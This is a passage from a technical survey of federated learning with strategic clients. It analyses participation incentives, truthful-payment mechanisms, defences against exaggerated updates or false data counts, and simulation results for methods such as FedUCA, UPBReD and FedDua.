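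For equal intended weights, Yashwanth and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the weights is on average at most $(n-1)/[m(n\delta+1)]$, where $\delta$ controls how equal the random probabilities are. With ten clients and five lists, the bound on the training error is $1.14\sigma_g^2$ at the default $\delta=0.5$ and $0.0008\sigma_g^2$ at $\delta=1{,}000$. In their image experiment, the distance peaked at about 0.25, corresponding to an error of at most $0.63\sigma_g^2$.

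$E_{\text{sys}}$ comes from clients that stay out. FedUCA keeps using their most recent update instead of setting their weight to zero, so their data continue to influence the model. The term is of order $(m-S)\sigma^2$, where $S$ is here the smallest number of clients that take part in any round and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradients. This is plausibly because the noise in an old update repeats every round instead of averaging out. The fallback rule guarantees only that $S$ is at least 1, so with ten clients the term may be as large as $9\sigma^2$, up to a constant.

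The theorem can handle clients that react to the model because all their decisions for a round depend only on what happened before it. Given that history, the weights are fixed numbers, so the basic descent inequality applies. The result is weak because the proof makes no use of how clients react, and so cannot show that the weights settle or that the errors shrink.

### What each proof assumes

All four methods in the table rely on honest reports.

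| Method | Loss | How clients react | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPBReD | Average value strongly concave in the model | Adjust their contributions gradually, with weak feedback | Approaches an equilibrium of contributions and model at a geometric rate |
| 2P-UPBReD | Strongly convex | In any way, because the payments outweigh it | Full contribution and the best model |
| ADA-GD | Convex, with one model that gives everyone zero loss | Leave for good once satisfied | Nobody leaves, average loss at most $\varepsilon+3\delta$, no rate |
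| FedUCA | Smooth, can be non-convex | Stay out while the shared model seems worse than their own, but return within a fixed time | Squared gradient falls to a floor that does not vanish |

The proofs also make different assumptions about the data. Doshi and colleagues assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which excludes the variation that Procaccia and colleagues consider typical of federated learning. Han and colleagues allow the data to differ but require that one model suit every client perfectly. Only Yashwanth and colleagues allow clients to want different models, and they get the weakest guarantee.

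None of these theorems covers a hospital that leaves permanently because the model performs badly on its data. In the convex example with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the model moves from 0.5 towards 0.75. If client 1 quits when its loss exceeds 0.2, it leaves as the model passes 0.63, and training continues to 1, the model that client 2 would have trained alone. The server could have kept both clients by lowering client 2's weight to 0.63 or less, but only if it had known client 1's limit before the model crossed it.

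## Mechanism theory: payments, prices and truthful reports

A server can change the equilibrium by paying clients, charging them, or giving some of them a worse model. 2P-UPBReD does this with transfers and FedUCA does it with weights used as rewards, but both methods assume honest reports. A rule that depends on reported costs, data or gradients can give clients a reason to misreport them. A rule is truthful if no client gains by misreporting.

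### Paying clients what their data cost

In the model of Procaccia and colleagues, a planner asks the clients to describe their data, uses a linear program to work out how many examples each should contribute, and can enforce the result. A client could describe its data falsely so that the program asks less of it. To prevent this, the planner pays client $i$

$$t_i=c_iN_i+C_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of one example and $C_i$ is a constant. If a good enough model is worth 1, the client ends up with $1+C_i$ when the model meets its accuracy target and $C_i$ when it does not, however many examples it supplies. An honest description guarantees that the model meets the target, so lying cannot help.

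For two clients, they also proved that no other payment based on contributions is truthful when the planner uses an approximate allocation like theirs. Because the allocation is approximate, the program sometimes asks for either 500 or 501 examples depending on the client's description, even though both numbers meet every target. If the planner paid more than $c_i$ for the extra example, the client would choose the description that leads to 501, and if it paid less, the client would choose the one that leads to 500.

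The planner bears the cost, but it can recover some of it by charging an entry fee, which means making $C_i$ negative. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob need one example each if they cooperate, and Alice needs 160 if she trains alone. At 0.001 per example, a fee of 0.001 from each covers the payments, and Alice would accept any fee up to 0.16. But the planner cannot base a client's fee on that client's own description, so if the descriptions required 50 examples from each, the payments would total 0.1 and the fees only 0.002.

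The rule also requires the planner to know $c_i$, because a client that could name its own cost would overstate it and keep the difference. Procaccia and colleagues argue that costs are often public, for instance when a platform posts a price per label. Checking that clients used the examples is harder, and the paper suggests cryptographic proofs or auditable records.

The planner could instead let clients choose their contributions and pay each one an amount equal to the benefit its data bring to the others. In the two-client game with flat prices, this would raise the total from 1,000 examples to 1,414, the planner's total. For clients whose data differ, *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) compares a payment of this type with a budget-balanced one based on the Shapley value, under which each client's net benefit reflects what it adds to the federation.

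### Giving low contributors a worse model

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, showed how to prevent free-riding without money. The server publishes a rule that ties the accuracy of each client's model to the client's contribution. The rule must give each client at least the accuracy it could reach alone, and can give at most the accuracy of a model trained on everyone's data. Within these limits, the server aims to collect as much data as possible.

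In the two-client game, a model trained on $S$ examples is worth $1-100/S$ and each example costs 0.0001. A client alone would use 1,000 examples, for a payoff of 0.8 after costs. The server can give a client that contributes up to 1,000 examples only the model it could have trained alone. For each further example, the server raises the value of the client's model by slightly more than the example costs, until the client has the full model. Each client then contributes about 1,707 examples, and the full model is worth 0.971 to each. Under free-riding, the clients contribute 1,000 examples in total and the model is worth 0.9 to each.

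The clients gain almost nothing, because each is left with about 0.8, as if it had trained alone. The rule turns the entire gain from cooperation into more data, which Karimireddy and colleagues argue is best for society in the long run. It also makes the aggregation weights less sensitive to costs. When client 2's examples cost 1% more than client 1's, client 1's weight is 0.501 under this rule, compared with 1 under free-riding.

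The server has to know each client's cost. If client 1 overstates its cost as 0.0002, the server doubles the reward for each further example. Client 1 then contributes about 1,245 examples instead of 1,707, and its net payoff rises from 0.8 to 0.842. To make honesty worthwhile, the server must let low-cost clients keep some of the gain, called an information rent.

The clients in this setting send their data to the server, which can train a weaker model on part of the data. In federated averaging, the server sends the current model to clients in every round, so it would have to degrade those copies too.

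*FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) adds a contest meant to make clients report their costs truthfully. Each client pays a penalty if it uses a different amount of data than it would use alone at its reported cost. It also pays a fee equal to its remaining gain from taking part. After training, the server puts the clients into random groups of three. The client whose reported cost lies between the other two wins about three times the average fee, and the losers end up as well off as if they had trained alone.

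The penalty and the fee together take away exactly what a client gains from the others' data. Each client therefore does best by using as much data as it would alone, which is 1,000 examples in the two-client game. The reported cost then affects only the chance of winning, which is $2F(1-F)$ if a share $F$ of the other clients have lower costs. This chance is highest at $F=1/2$.

Truthful reporting is therefore optimal only if each client believes its true cost is as likely to be above another client's as below it, which the theorem assumes. A hospital that knew its records were unusually expensive to label would gain by reporting a middling cost. The clients' beliefs are also inconsistent with one another, because every client expects to win half the time but only one in three can win. The experiments do not test the theorem's assumption, because they draw the rivals' costs from a bell curve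 centred on each client's own true cost.

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) also avoids money. The server scores each client's submitted data against the other clients' data, then returns a random subset of those other data whose size depends on the score. On average, an honest client gets a value halfway between that of its own data and that of the others' combined data, so it gives up half of the possible gain. If a client's 1,000 examples are worth 0.9 and the others' 4,000 are worth 0.975, the client expects 0.9375, the value of 1,600 examples. The method needs a prior over the possible data distributions and, unlike federated learning, requires clients to hand over their data.

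### Prices set by a server that moves first

In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, the server announces a price, and the clients then choose their best responses. To set the price, the server predicts these responses and how much they will improve the model. Many papers use a convergence bound to predict the improvement.

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (Yuan and Wang, 2024) applies this to clients that add noise to their updates to protect their data. A client's privacy budget $\rho$ measures how much its updates may reveal, and the variance of its noise is proportional to $1/\rho$. The server pays the client $R\rho$, and the client's privacy cost is proportional to $\rho^2$.

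Consider a simplified version with one client and one round, in which the server pays a price $R$ per unit of privacy budget $\rho$. If the client's privacy cost is $\rho^2/2$, it chooses $\rho=R$. Suppose that, under the convergence bound, noise adds $A/\rho$ to the server's objective. The server then minimises $A/R+R^2$, which gives $R^3=A/2$. With $A=2$, both the price and the privacy budget are 1. If the server could instead reimburse the client's exact privacy cost, it would buy a budget of 1.26. A uniform price is more expensive because the server also pays it on units that the client would have sold for less.

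The result depends on the accuracy of the bound. If the bound overstates the harm from noise by a factor of eight, the server buys twice the privacy budget and pays four times as much. Convergence bounds are often this loose because they are meant to show how errors shrink, not to predict accuracy.

In the full model, the server picks clients with probabilities proportional to their privacy budgets, so clients that reveal less are paid less often. Clients cannot see one another's budgets and rely on an estimate of the average that the server computes before training. Yuan and Wang prove that if the server picked clients uniformly instead, selfish choices could make total welfare arbitrarily worse than the best possible. With their method, the ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare under selfish choices has an upper limit.

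The prices are derived from a bound that assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, under which every stationary point is a global minimum. The theorem for non-convex losses assumes that the loss lies on or above each of its tangents, which is a definition of convexity. The theorem's bound also grows with the number of rounds, so it does not show that training converges.

Later papers apply the same approach to other choices. In *FEDBUD* (2026), clients choose their batch sizes and privacy levels, and the server's cost again contains a convergence bound. In *CoSIFL* (2025), the server sets a total reward and the number of rounds. For a given number of rounds, exactly one set of participating clients is an equilibrium, but finding the server's best choice takes so much computation that the paper approximates it. In *Degree of Staleness-Aware Data Updating in Federated Learning* (2025), the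 server announces a payment and the share of old data that clients keep, and each client decides how much fresh data to collect.

### Competitors that corrupt their updates

Paying for data does not ensure honest updates. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that want a good model for themselves and bad models for their rivals. In the simplest case, $m$ clients estimate a mean by averaging their own estimates. Client $i$'s reward is the rivals' average squared error minus $\lambda_i$ times its own.

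A client can add random noise to the estimate it sends. The noise harms only its rivals, because the client knows what it added and can subtract it from the average it receives. Rivals can protect themselves by giving more weight to their own data. But as long as they give the server's average any weight, the client gains by adding more noise, so no equilibrium with finite noise exists.

The remedy is to charge each client $C$ times the squared distance between its message and the average message, and to divide the money equally among the other clients. With three clients, noise of variance 9 raises each rival's squared error by 1. It raises the sender's charge by $4C$, but it also moves the average away from the other two messages, which brings the sender $C$ in return. Honesty is therefore the best response to honest rivals if $3C>1$. For $m$ clients the condition is

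$$C>\frac{1}{(m-1)^2-1}.$$

When every client is honest, the expected payments are zero. With at least three clients, client $i$ prefers joining to working alone if it cares enough about its own accuracy, specifically if $\lambda_i>m/(m-1)^2$.

Dorner and colleagues also propose a version without money, in which the server returns a noisier average to clients whose messages look suspicious. The published theorem omitted a necessary condition, which they discovered while using a language model to formalise the paper in the proof assistant Lean. A client that ignores the server's average is not harmed when that average gets worse, so it can send unlimited noise. The corrected theorem therefore limits how much weight clients may give to their own data.

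When training takes many rounds, the charge applies in each one. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with at least three clients and a strongly convex loss, a large enough charge limits a rational client's noise to any chosen level, whatever the other clients do. The gap between the loss and its minimum then falls at the usual rate of order $1/(mT)$. The theorem covers only added noise, which clients must choose in advance, not updates skewed in a particular direction.

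### Clients that exaggerate

Clients that do not compete may still manipulate their updates if they want different models. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy et al., 2024) gives an example with four clients whose losses, apart from constants, are $x^2$, $(x-1)^2$, $3(x-2)^2$ and $(x-0.5)^2$. Honest training ends at 1.25. If the first client triples its gradients, training ends at 0.9375 and the client's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88. Under equal weights, multiplying every update by $a$ raises a client's effective weight from $1/m$ to $a/(a+m-1)$. Exaggerating updates therefore has the same effect as reporting an inflated example count, and it works even if the server ignores example counts.

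Let $y_i$ be the update that client $i$ sends. Their payment rule charges it

$$t_i=C\Big(\|y_i\|^2-\frac1{m-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\|y_j\|^2\Big),$$

so clients that send larger updates than average pay the others. The rule is budget balanced, and the server needs only the updates to calculate the payments.

A worked example uses the two clients from the earlier convex case, with the model at 0.5 and one round left at a step size of 1. The honest updates are 0.5 and $-0.5$, which cancel. If client 2 multiplies its update by $a$, the model moves to $0.25+0.25a$. The table gives client 2's outcomes when $C=0.25$ and client 1 is honest.

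| Factor $a$ | New model | Client 2's loss | Payment to client 1 | Loss plus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Without payments, client 2 would choose a factor of 3. With them, its best factor is $3/(1+8C)$, so it reports honestly at $C=0.25$, still exaggerates by two thirds at $C=0.1$, and understates its update at $C=0.5$, where its best factor is 0.6. The theorems of Chakarov and colleagues do not cover understating, because they only allow factors of at least 1 in absolute value.

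With two clients, the one that exaggerates pays only until training settles, because the two updates then cancel and have the same size. With an exaggeration factor of 3 and steps of 0.1, its payments over all rounds total $8.9C$. Its gain is 0.094, so any $C$ above about 0.011 deters this exaggeration.

Chakarov and colleagues prove approximate truthfulness for training with random gradients and many rounds. If everyone else is honest, a client can gain only a limited amount by lying, and its best response stays close to the truth. In that response, the expected squared distance between the scaled update and the true one is at most $\varepsilon^2$, and the added noise has size at most $\varepsilon$.

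Suppose all clients are approximately truthful, every client's loss is $L$-smooth and $\mu$-strongly convex, and the step sizes shrink suitably. The theorem then says that after $T$ rounds

$$\mathbb E f(x_T)-f_{\min}\le\max\Big\{\frac{16L\,(2\varepsilon^2+M+M_V\zeta^2)}{3m\mu^2(\eta_0+T)},\ \frac{(\eta_0+1)\,(f(x_1)-f_{\min})}{\eta_0+T}\Big\}.$$

Here $M$ and $M_V$ bound the gradient noise, $\zeta^2$ bounds how much the clients' squared gradients differ, and $\eta_0$ is a constant.

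The bound falls to zero even if $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, which seems too strong. In the convex example, if client 2 exaggerates by 10% in every round, the final model moves from 0.5 to 0.524, and more rounds do not correct this. A floor of up to $\varepsilon^2/(2\mu)$ would be consistent with such small, persistent exaggeration.

The payments the theorem requires are also impractical in long runs. Once the step sizes are small, the coefficient $C$ must be about $\sqrt2$ times larger for each round that remains. With 100 rounds to go, it is about $10^{15}$ times its final value. The bound on the gain from lying grows in the same way, so it guarantees little. Chakarov and colleagues used small constant coefficients in their experiments.

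### Payments between neighbours and payments for agreement

Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, remove the growing gain and the server. Each client averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network and then takes its own gradient step. For each client, the payment rule calculates

$$\|x_{i,t+1}-2x_{i,t}+x_{i,t-1}\|^2,$$

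which measures how much the latest change in its model differs from the previous one. Of two neighbours, the one with the larger value pays the other in proportion to the difference. Both have seen all the models involved, so either can check the sum.

Chen and Wang prove that a client's most profitable exaggeration shrinks to zero when its neighbours are honest. The client's total gain from manipulation stays finite even over infinitely many rounds, and training converges to the exact minimum. For strongly convex losses, the squared distance to the minimum falls like $T^{-v}$ with $v$ between 1/2 and 2/3, slower than the usual $1/T$. Stronger truthfulness requires higher payments, which could discourage some clients from taking part.

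They exclude factors below 1 because a smaller update usually gives a client less influence. But they acknowledge that a malicious client could collect payments by always using tiny gradients. A selfish client might do the same if the payments were large enough, since it would also save the cost of training.

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) pays clients for agreeing with each other instead of charging for size. It treats each model parameter as a question about whether its value should rise or fall, and clients report the signs of their updates. Payments of this type typically reward agreement on the same question and deduct for agreement across different questions, so two clients that always answer "rise" earn nothing. The paper assumes that clients care only about their expected payment minus effort, that they either train or do nothing,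 and that the questions are drawn independently from one distribution. Independence is a strong assumption for the parameters of a single network, and clients with different data may honestly disagree about the signs.

### Where the guarantees stop

The table lists who pays under each rule and what the rule needs to know.

| Rule | Who pays | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sample costs, Procaccia and colleagues | The planner, minus any fixed fees | Cost per example and the amount of data really used |
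| Weaker models, Karimireddy and colleagues | Nobody | Cost per example and the amount of data contributed |
| Contest, Bornstein and colleagues | The other clients | The amount of data really used |
| Privacy prices, Yuan and Wang | The server | Clients' privacy costs and the constants of the bound |
| Charge for distance from the average, Dorner and colleagues | Clients that stand out | How much clients value harm to rivals |
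| Charge for size, Chakarov and colleagues | Clients with large updates | How strongly clients' rewards depend on the model |
| Payments between neighbours, Chen and Wang | Neighbours whose models change more abruptly | How strongly clients' rewards depend on the model |

No proof that clients will send truthful updates covers non-convex losses. Strong convexity limits how far one altered update can move the final model, because later training steps shrink the difference it makes. In the earlier non-convex example, one more training example moved the final model from 0.59 to $-1.15$. Near such a threshold, a small exaggeration could greatly benefit a client, and a charge based on the exaggeration's size would not reflect that benefit. Bornstein and colleagues start from a convergence bound for non-convex losses, but they use it as the client's payoff, so the clients in their theory value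 small gradients rather than accuracy.

Most of the truthfulness results also assume that the other clients are honest or do not collude. Suppose three clients should all send 0, but two of them agree to send 1. Under the rule of Dorner and colleagues, the honest client is furthest from the average, so it pays $C/3$ and the other two receive $C/6$ each. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest equilibria exist but consider them hard to coordinate on. That argument is less convincing for a few hospitals that know one another than for thousands of strangers.

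False example counts remain a problem for any rule that rewards data. Chakarov and colleagues and Chen and Wang avoid it by weighting all clients equally. Under the rule of Procaccia and colleagues, a client that claims 1,000 examples but trains on none keeps the whole payment. Networks that pay strangers in tokens face the same problem, as does the contest of Bornstein and colleagues, in which the server calculates each client's fee from an amount of data it cannot observe.

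## Experiments with simulated strategic clients

Many of the theorems on strategic clients do not cover neural networks, so researchers also test their methods in simulation. They divide a public dataset among simulated clients, program each client to follow a rule the researchers chose, and train a real model. These experiments measure how well an algorithm works if clients follow that rule, but they do not test whether hospitals or phone owners would follow it.

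Some simulated clients make choices, for instance by weighing a payoff against a cost or by comparing the shared model with their own. Others follow a fixed script, such as claiming three times as much data as they have. Experiments with scripted clients can measure how much a lie harms the shared model, but not whether a client would want to tell it.

| Study | Data | Clients | What the clients do | Comparison |
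|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, FeMNIST, Twitter | 100 on CIFAR-10 | Adjust their contributions as their loss changes | FedAvg with all data, and with contributions chosen before training |
| Maleki and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 5 in two of three games | Adjust their contributions to a payoff that ignores the model | None |
| Yashwanth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST, 20 Newsgroups | 10 or 20 | Stay out unless the shared model beats their own | Other methods with a similar test |
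| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images | 100, of which 10 train per round | One client triples its stated example count | The same methods with honest counts |

### Clients that contribute less

Doshi and colleagues tested UPBReD, in which clients adjust their contributions while the model trains, and 2P-UPBReD, which adds payments between clients. They divided the CIFAR-10 images at random among 100 clients, about 500 each, and trained a network for 100 rounds. They also used part of FeMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which clients' data differ, and part of a set of tweets. Each client initially contributed between a third and two thirds of its data. An example cost its owner a random amount between 0 and 1, and the client's benefit was a constant minus the model's loss on its own test data.

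One baseline was FedAvg with every client using all its data. In the other, clients fixed their contributions before training. Doshi and colleagues plot social welfare, the sum of the clients' benefits, and give no accuracy figures. On all three datasets, 2P-UPBReD matched FedAvg with full data in about the same running time, and it beat UPBReD in nearly every run.

The match with FedAvg follows from the experiment's design. The payment was 2 per example and no example cost more than 1, so the simulated clients contributed everything, and training proceeded as it would with obedient clients. The experiment confirms that the payments were large enough for clients programmed to respond to them. Doshi and colleagues also found that clients still contributed everything when payments were smaller than the theorem requires.

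This welfare measure omits the clients' costs, which are very large here. A model that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of $\ln 10$, or 2.3, so even a perfect model is worth only 2.3 more to a client than guessing. Using 500 images costs an average client 250. Taken literally, these numbers imply that a client paying for its own data would stop after about five images, and that full contribution leaves it about 248 worse off than staying away. The payments do not reduce this shortfall, because they cancel when all clients contribute equally. They make full contribution the best choice only for a client that cannot leave, which would owe the others 1,000 if it contributed nothing.

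The rule for adjusting contributions is also questionable. Each client estimates the value of an extra example by dividing the fall in its loss during one local training step by the latest change in its number of examples. But training usually lowers the loss whether or not the client has just added data. If the loss falls by 0.1 after the client adds two examples, the estimated value is 0.05 per example. If the loss falls by the same amount after the client removes two examples, the estimate is $-0.05$, and the client removes more.

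Contributions also change slowly under this rule. If each image costs 0.5, there are no payments, and the loss falls by up to 0.1 per step, a client that starts with 170 to 330 images drops only about 50 to 65 of them in 100 rounds. The UPBReD runs on CIFAR-10 therefore probably ended long before the clients reached an equilibrium, and much of UPBReD's shortfall against FedAvg may be due to the starting contributions.

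Maleki and colleagues ran IncentFedAvg with three games. The first used MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Its random discovery payoff makes a client's best contribution independent of what the others do. Clients took 1, 5, 10 or 20 local steps per round. With more local steps, the loss fell in fewer rounds, and the contributions settled, some above and some below their starting values.

These runs show that training can proceed while the weights change, but not how good the resulting model is. Maleki and colleagues claim competitive performance but plot only the loss and the contributions, without accuracy figures or a competing method. Running FedAvg on all the data would have shown how much performance is lost when clients hold back data. Running it with the equilibrium contributions fixed from the first round would have shown how much is lost because the weights change, which by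 the theorem should be little in a long run. The description of the CIFAR-10 network is also inconsistent, since it mentions convolutional layers but gives the parameter sizes of a plain two-layer network.

### The welfare term and the zero-sum game

In the second game, Maleki and colleagues dropped the penalty that had made the first one strongly monotone and added the welfare loss $h=\log(1+e^S)$ to choose among equilibria. Five clients could contribute up to 15,000, 8,000, 18,000, 6,000 and 13,000 MNIST images, or 60,000 in total. Within about 1,000 rounds, the three clients with the largest limits were contributing everything and the other two nothing, for a total of 46,000. They describe this as the welfare-maximising equilibrium.

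Minimising $h$ discourages clients from contributing data, and $h$ also violates the theory's assumption of strict convexity. A strictly convex function would be lower at (500, 500) than its average over (400, 600) and (600, 400), but $h$ is the same at all three points because it depends only on the total. For any total above a few dozen examples, $h$ is practically equal to $S$, so it adds a penalty of $\lambda_r$ per example in round $r$, the same for all clients.

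That surcharge may explain why two clients dropped out. In the first game, Maleki and colleagues drew each client's cost from a range that never exceeded its marginal payoff. If they reused those costs, every client gained from every example it contributed, and the only equilibrium was for all five to contribute their maximum. The surcharge shrinks only as $r^{-1/4}$. If it started at 1 per example, a client with a margin of 0.1 per example would stay at its minimum for 10,000 rounds, but the contributions settled within about 1,000.

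Alternatively, the experiment may have used higher costs for this game, as the paper's explanation that cost outweighed payoff for the two clients suggests. Those clients would then have stayed out even without a welfare term. Under either interpretation, the term did not select an equilibrium with more data. Zero contributions also fall outside the theory, which assumes that every client contributes at least one example.

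The third game is meant to be purely competitive. Client $i$'s payoff is the model's accuracy on its task, $a_i=1-\alpha_iS^{-\beta_i}$, and its cost is the sum of the other clients' payoffs. Let $g_i$ be the amount by which one more example raises $a_i$. Client $i$ gains from contributing more only if

$$g_i>\sum_{j\ne i}g_j.$$

At most one client can meet this condition, because two clients' gains cannot each exceed a sum that includes the other's. Maleki and colleagues report that clients 0 and 4 both rose to their maximum while the other three fell to zero. This outcome cannot be an equilibrium of the game as they define it, because at least one of the two would benefit from cutting back.

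Suppose the five gains are 5, 4, 1, 1 and 1. The client with a gain of 5 compares it with 7, the sum of the other gains, and cuts back. The other four clients also cut back. If clients instead compared their own gain with the average of the others', the clients with gains of 5 and 4 would contribute more and the other three less, which is the reported pattern. The program may have used a different rule from the one in the paper, though other errors could produce the same curves.

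The theorems would not apply to this game even if the program were correct. If the five clients have the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each client's cost minus payoff is three times the accuracy. This is concave in the client's contribution, but the theorems require a convex function. The game is also not monotone, because the sum in the definition of monotonicity is negative whenever the two strategy profiles being compared have different total contributions. As Maleki and colleagues acknowledge, the game is zero-sum only for two clients.

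### Clients that leave

Yashwanth and colleagues simulated clients that take part only if the shared model serves them better than their own. They split CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST among 10 clients and CIFAR-100 among 20. Each client got some of the classes, in uneven proportions. In the harder of two splits, the training data were more uneven than the held-out data that clients used to judge the models. Training lasted 100 rounds, and the reported accuracy is the average over the last ten rounds and three runs.

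They compared FedUCA, which adjusts the weights to keep clients participating, with four existing methods. FedProx penalises copies that move far from the shared model, IncFL tends to favour clients whose models agree with the shared one, and AAggFF-S revises the weights from round to round. The fourth is FedAvg, which they also ran with every client forced to take part for the first five rounds. The table gives the shared model's accuracy on the harder split, with the average participation rate in brackets where reported.

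| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 16.6% (11%) | 53.3% (5%) | 4.1% (2%) |
| FedProx | 17.4% (11%) | 54.7% (5%) | 6.4% (2%) |
| AAggFF-S | 16.1% (1%) | 52.8% (5%) | 5.6% (2%) |
| IncFL | 32.4% (10%) | 37.1% (35%) | 4.2% (2%) |
| FedAvg after five forced rounds | 47.7% | 77.6% | 33.5% |
| FedUCA | 66.9% (53%) | 83.2% (53%) | 42.5% (54%) |

Yashwanth and colleagues attribute the collapse of the existing methods to a feedback loop. The first average combined very different models and performed worse for most clients than their own models, so they rejected it. The server then received fewer updates, which made the next average worse. Five forced rounds closed about 60% of the gap between FedAvg and FedUCA on CIFAR-10, so a large part of the collapse came from a bad start.

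Differences in how the methods treat absent clients may account for more of the gap. Yashwanth and colleagues write that all methods reuse old updates in the same way, but their pseudocode differs between methods. Under FedAvg, the server includes in its average the last model that each absent client sent. If one client in ten takes part, nine tenths of the new model consists of old copies, which hold it back. Under FedUCA, the server instead applies absent clients' last changes to the current model, so the model can keep moving. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, some of FedUCA's advantage does not come from how it sets the weights.

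On the text dataset 20 Newsgroups, with ten clients, FedUCA reached 48.3% accuracy and 66% participation, while AAggFF-S, the best of the other methods, reached 22.8% and 8%. Higher participation did not always bring much higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, FedUCA lost nearly half its participants when its server computed one list of weights instead of averaging five, but accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 63.8%.

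The results also depend on how clients decide whether to participate. Besides the default rules, Yashwanth and colleagues tried a strict test of measured accuracy for FedUCA, and a common threshold for all methods that combines the accuracy of the shared model with that of the client's own model. The table gives accuracy on the harder CIFAR-10 split, with participation in brackets.

| How clients decide | FedUCA | FedAvg | FedAvg after five forced rounds |
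|---|---|---|---|
| FedUCA's clients use fitted curves, others measured accuracy | 66.9% (53%) | 16.6% (11%) | 47.7% |
| All use measured accuracy | 58% (40%) | 16.6% (11%) | 47.7% |
| All use the common threshold | 48.1% (44%) | 25.7% (26%) | 47.1% (43%) |

With the common threshold, FedUCA's lead over FedAvg with a forced start shrinks to one point, which is less than the variation between runs. On the easier split the lead remains large, at 67.0% against 47.7%. So which method is better depends on a detail of client behaviour that nobody has measured in real federations. Yashwanth and colleagues also point out that a forced start needs someone with the money or authority to impose it.

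All these figures describe the shared model. A client that stays out keeps training its own model, but Yashwanth and colleagues do not report how accurate those models are, so FedAvg's 16.6% does not mean that clients were left with a useless model. The same problem affects their comparison with methods that give each client a personal model. On CIFAR-10, participation was 8% for one such method, Ditto, because clients with a good personal model had little reason to accept the shared one. The clients may still have had accurate models.

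The choice of data affects the results as much as the choice of rule. Yashwanth and colleagues avoided data splits in which clients would take part under any method, since these would not show differences between the methods. Zal and colleagues found that full participation was nearly always stable, but all the clients in their experiments wanted the same model. Neither result is an estimate of how often real organisations would leave, which depends on how different their data are.

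Clients can also leave because they are satisfied. In the simulation by Han and colleagues, such departures more than halved average accuracy. FedUCA's remedy of serving clients better would not help in this case, since a better model would make them leave sooner.

Yashwanth and colleagues also calculated the cost of paying clients to participate. In their auction, each client names a price per round, and the server hires the clients with the lowest prices and pays each of them the lowest rejected price. With ten clients, prices spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and 100 rounds, keeping five clients costs about 523, although those five would have accepted about 386 in total. Keeping nine costs about 1,268. The server can never hire all ten, because it needs a rejected client to set the price. The prices in this calculation do not depend on the model, so a client asks for the same amount however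 well the model works for it.

### Clients that misreport

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the server picked 10 of 100 clients at random in each round and weighted them by the number of examples they reported. One client reported three times as much data as it had. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the shared model's accuracy by 2.58 percentage points under FedAvg, 3.79 under FedProx, 3.2 under Scaffold and 3.51 under Ditto. Accuracy also fluctuated more during training.

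The effect of the lie depends on which client lies in each round, which Wu and colleagues do not specify. If the ten clients in a round hold equal amounts of data and one of them triples its count, its weight in that round rises from 10% to 25%. If the same client lies throughout but the server picks it only one time in ten, its average weight rises from 1% to 2.5%. If a different client lies in each round, nobody gains lasting influence, and the lie only makes the average noisier, as if the server had picked eight clients instead of ten. A drop of about three points would be surprisingly large if the only liar were a client with an average weight of 1%, and less surprising if every round included a lying client.

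Their defence, FedDua, estimates a client's example count from how far its model moved. If every training step went in the same direction, the number of steps would equal the distance moved divided by the product of the step size and the average gradient norm. Real steps partly cancel, so FedDua also divides by a correction factor $\alpha$. For example, 60 steps of size 0.1 with an average gradient norm of 1 would move the model by 6 if they all pointed the same way. If it moves by only 1.5, $\alpha$ is 0.25, and $1.5/(0.1\times1\times0.25)$ gives 60 steps. With batches of ten, that means 600 examples.

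A small extra network on the client's side predicts $\alpha$, and the server compares it with values from its own trial runs. If the value looks false, the server uses the estimated example count instead of the stated one. With this check, accuracy under all four methods stayed close to its level with honest clients. However, the experiment only tests the defence against a client that lies about its example count and is honest about everything else. The client also supplies the average gradient and $\alpha$, and understating the average gradient by a factor of three would triple the estimated count as well. The server cannot check the average gradient directly because it never sees the data.

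Selfish clients can do more damage by changing their updates. In *Tackling Selfish Clients in Federated Learning*, Augello, Gupta and colleagues (2024) simulated clients that skew their updates to pull the shared model towards their own data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, selfish behaviour by 2% of the clients lowered accuracy by up to 36%. Their defence, RFL-Self, uses the median size of the updates in each round to estimate what the selfish clients would have sent honestly, and uses those estimates in the average in place of the selfish updates.

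The median works well against crude exaggeration. If 2 of 100 equally weighted clients scaled up their updates, they would need a factor of 49 to gain half the total influence, and such updates are easy to spot. An update three times its honest size is harder to tell from the honest update of a client with unusual data.

Yashwanth and colleagues simulated clients that all overstated the accuracy they needed to take part. When they added 5%, participation fell from 53% to 40% and accuracy from 66.9% to 63.9%. At 10%, participation fell to 1.3% and accuracy to 10.8%, about the level of guessing. The paper suggests that if any rational client inflated its requirement, all would, and the federation they depend on would collapse.

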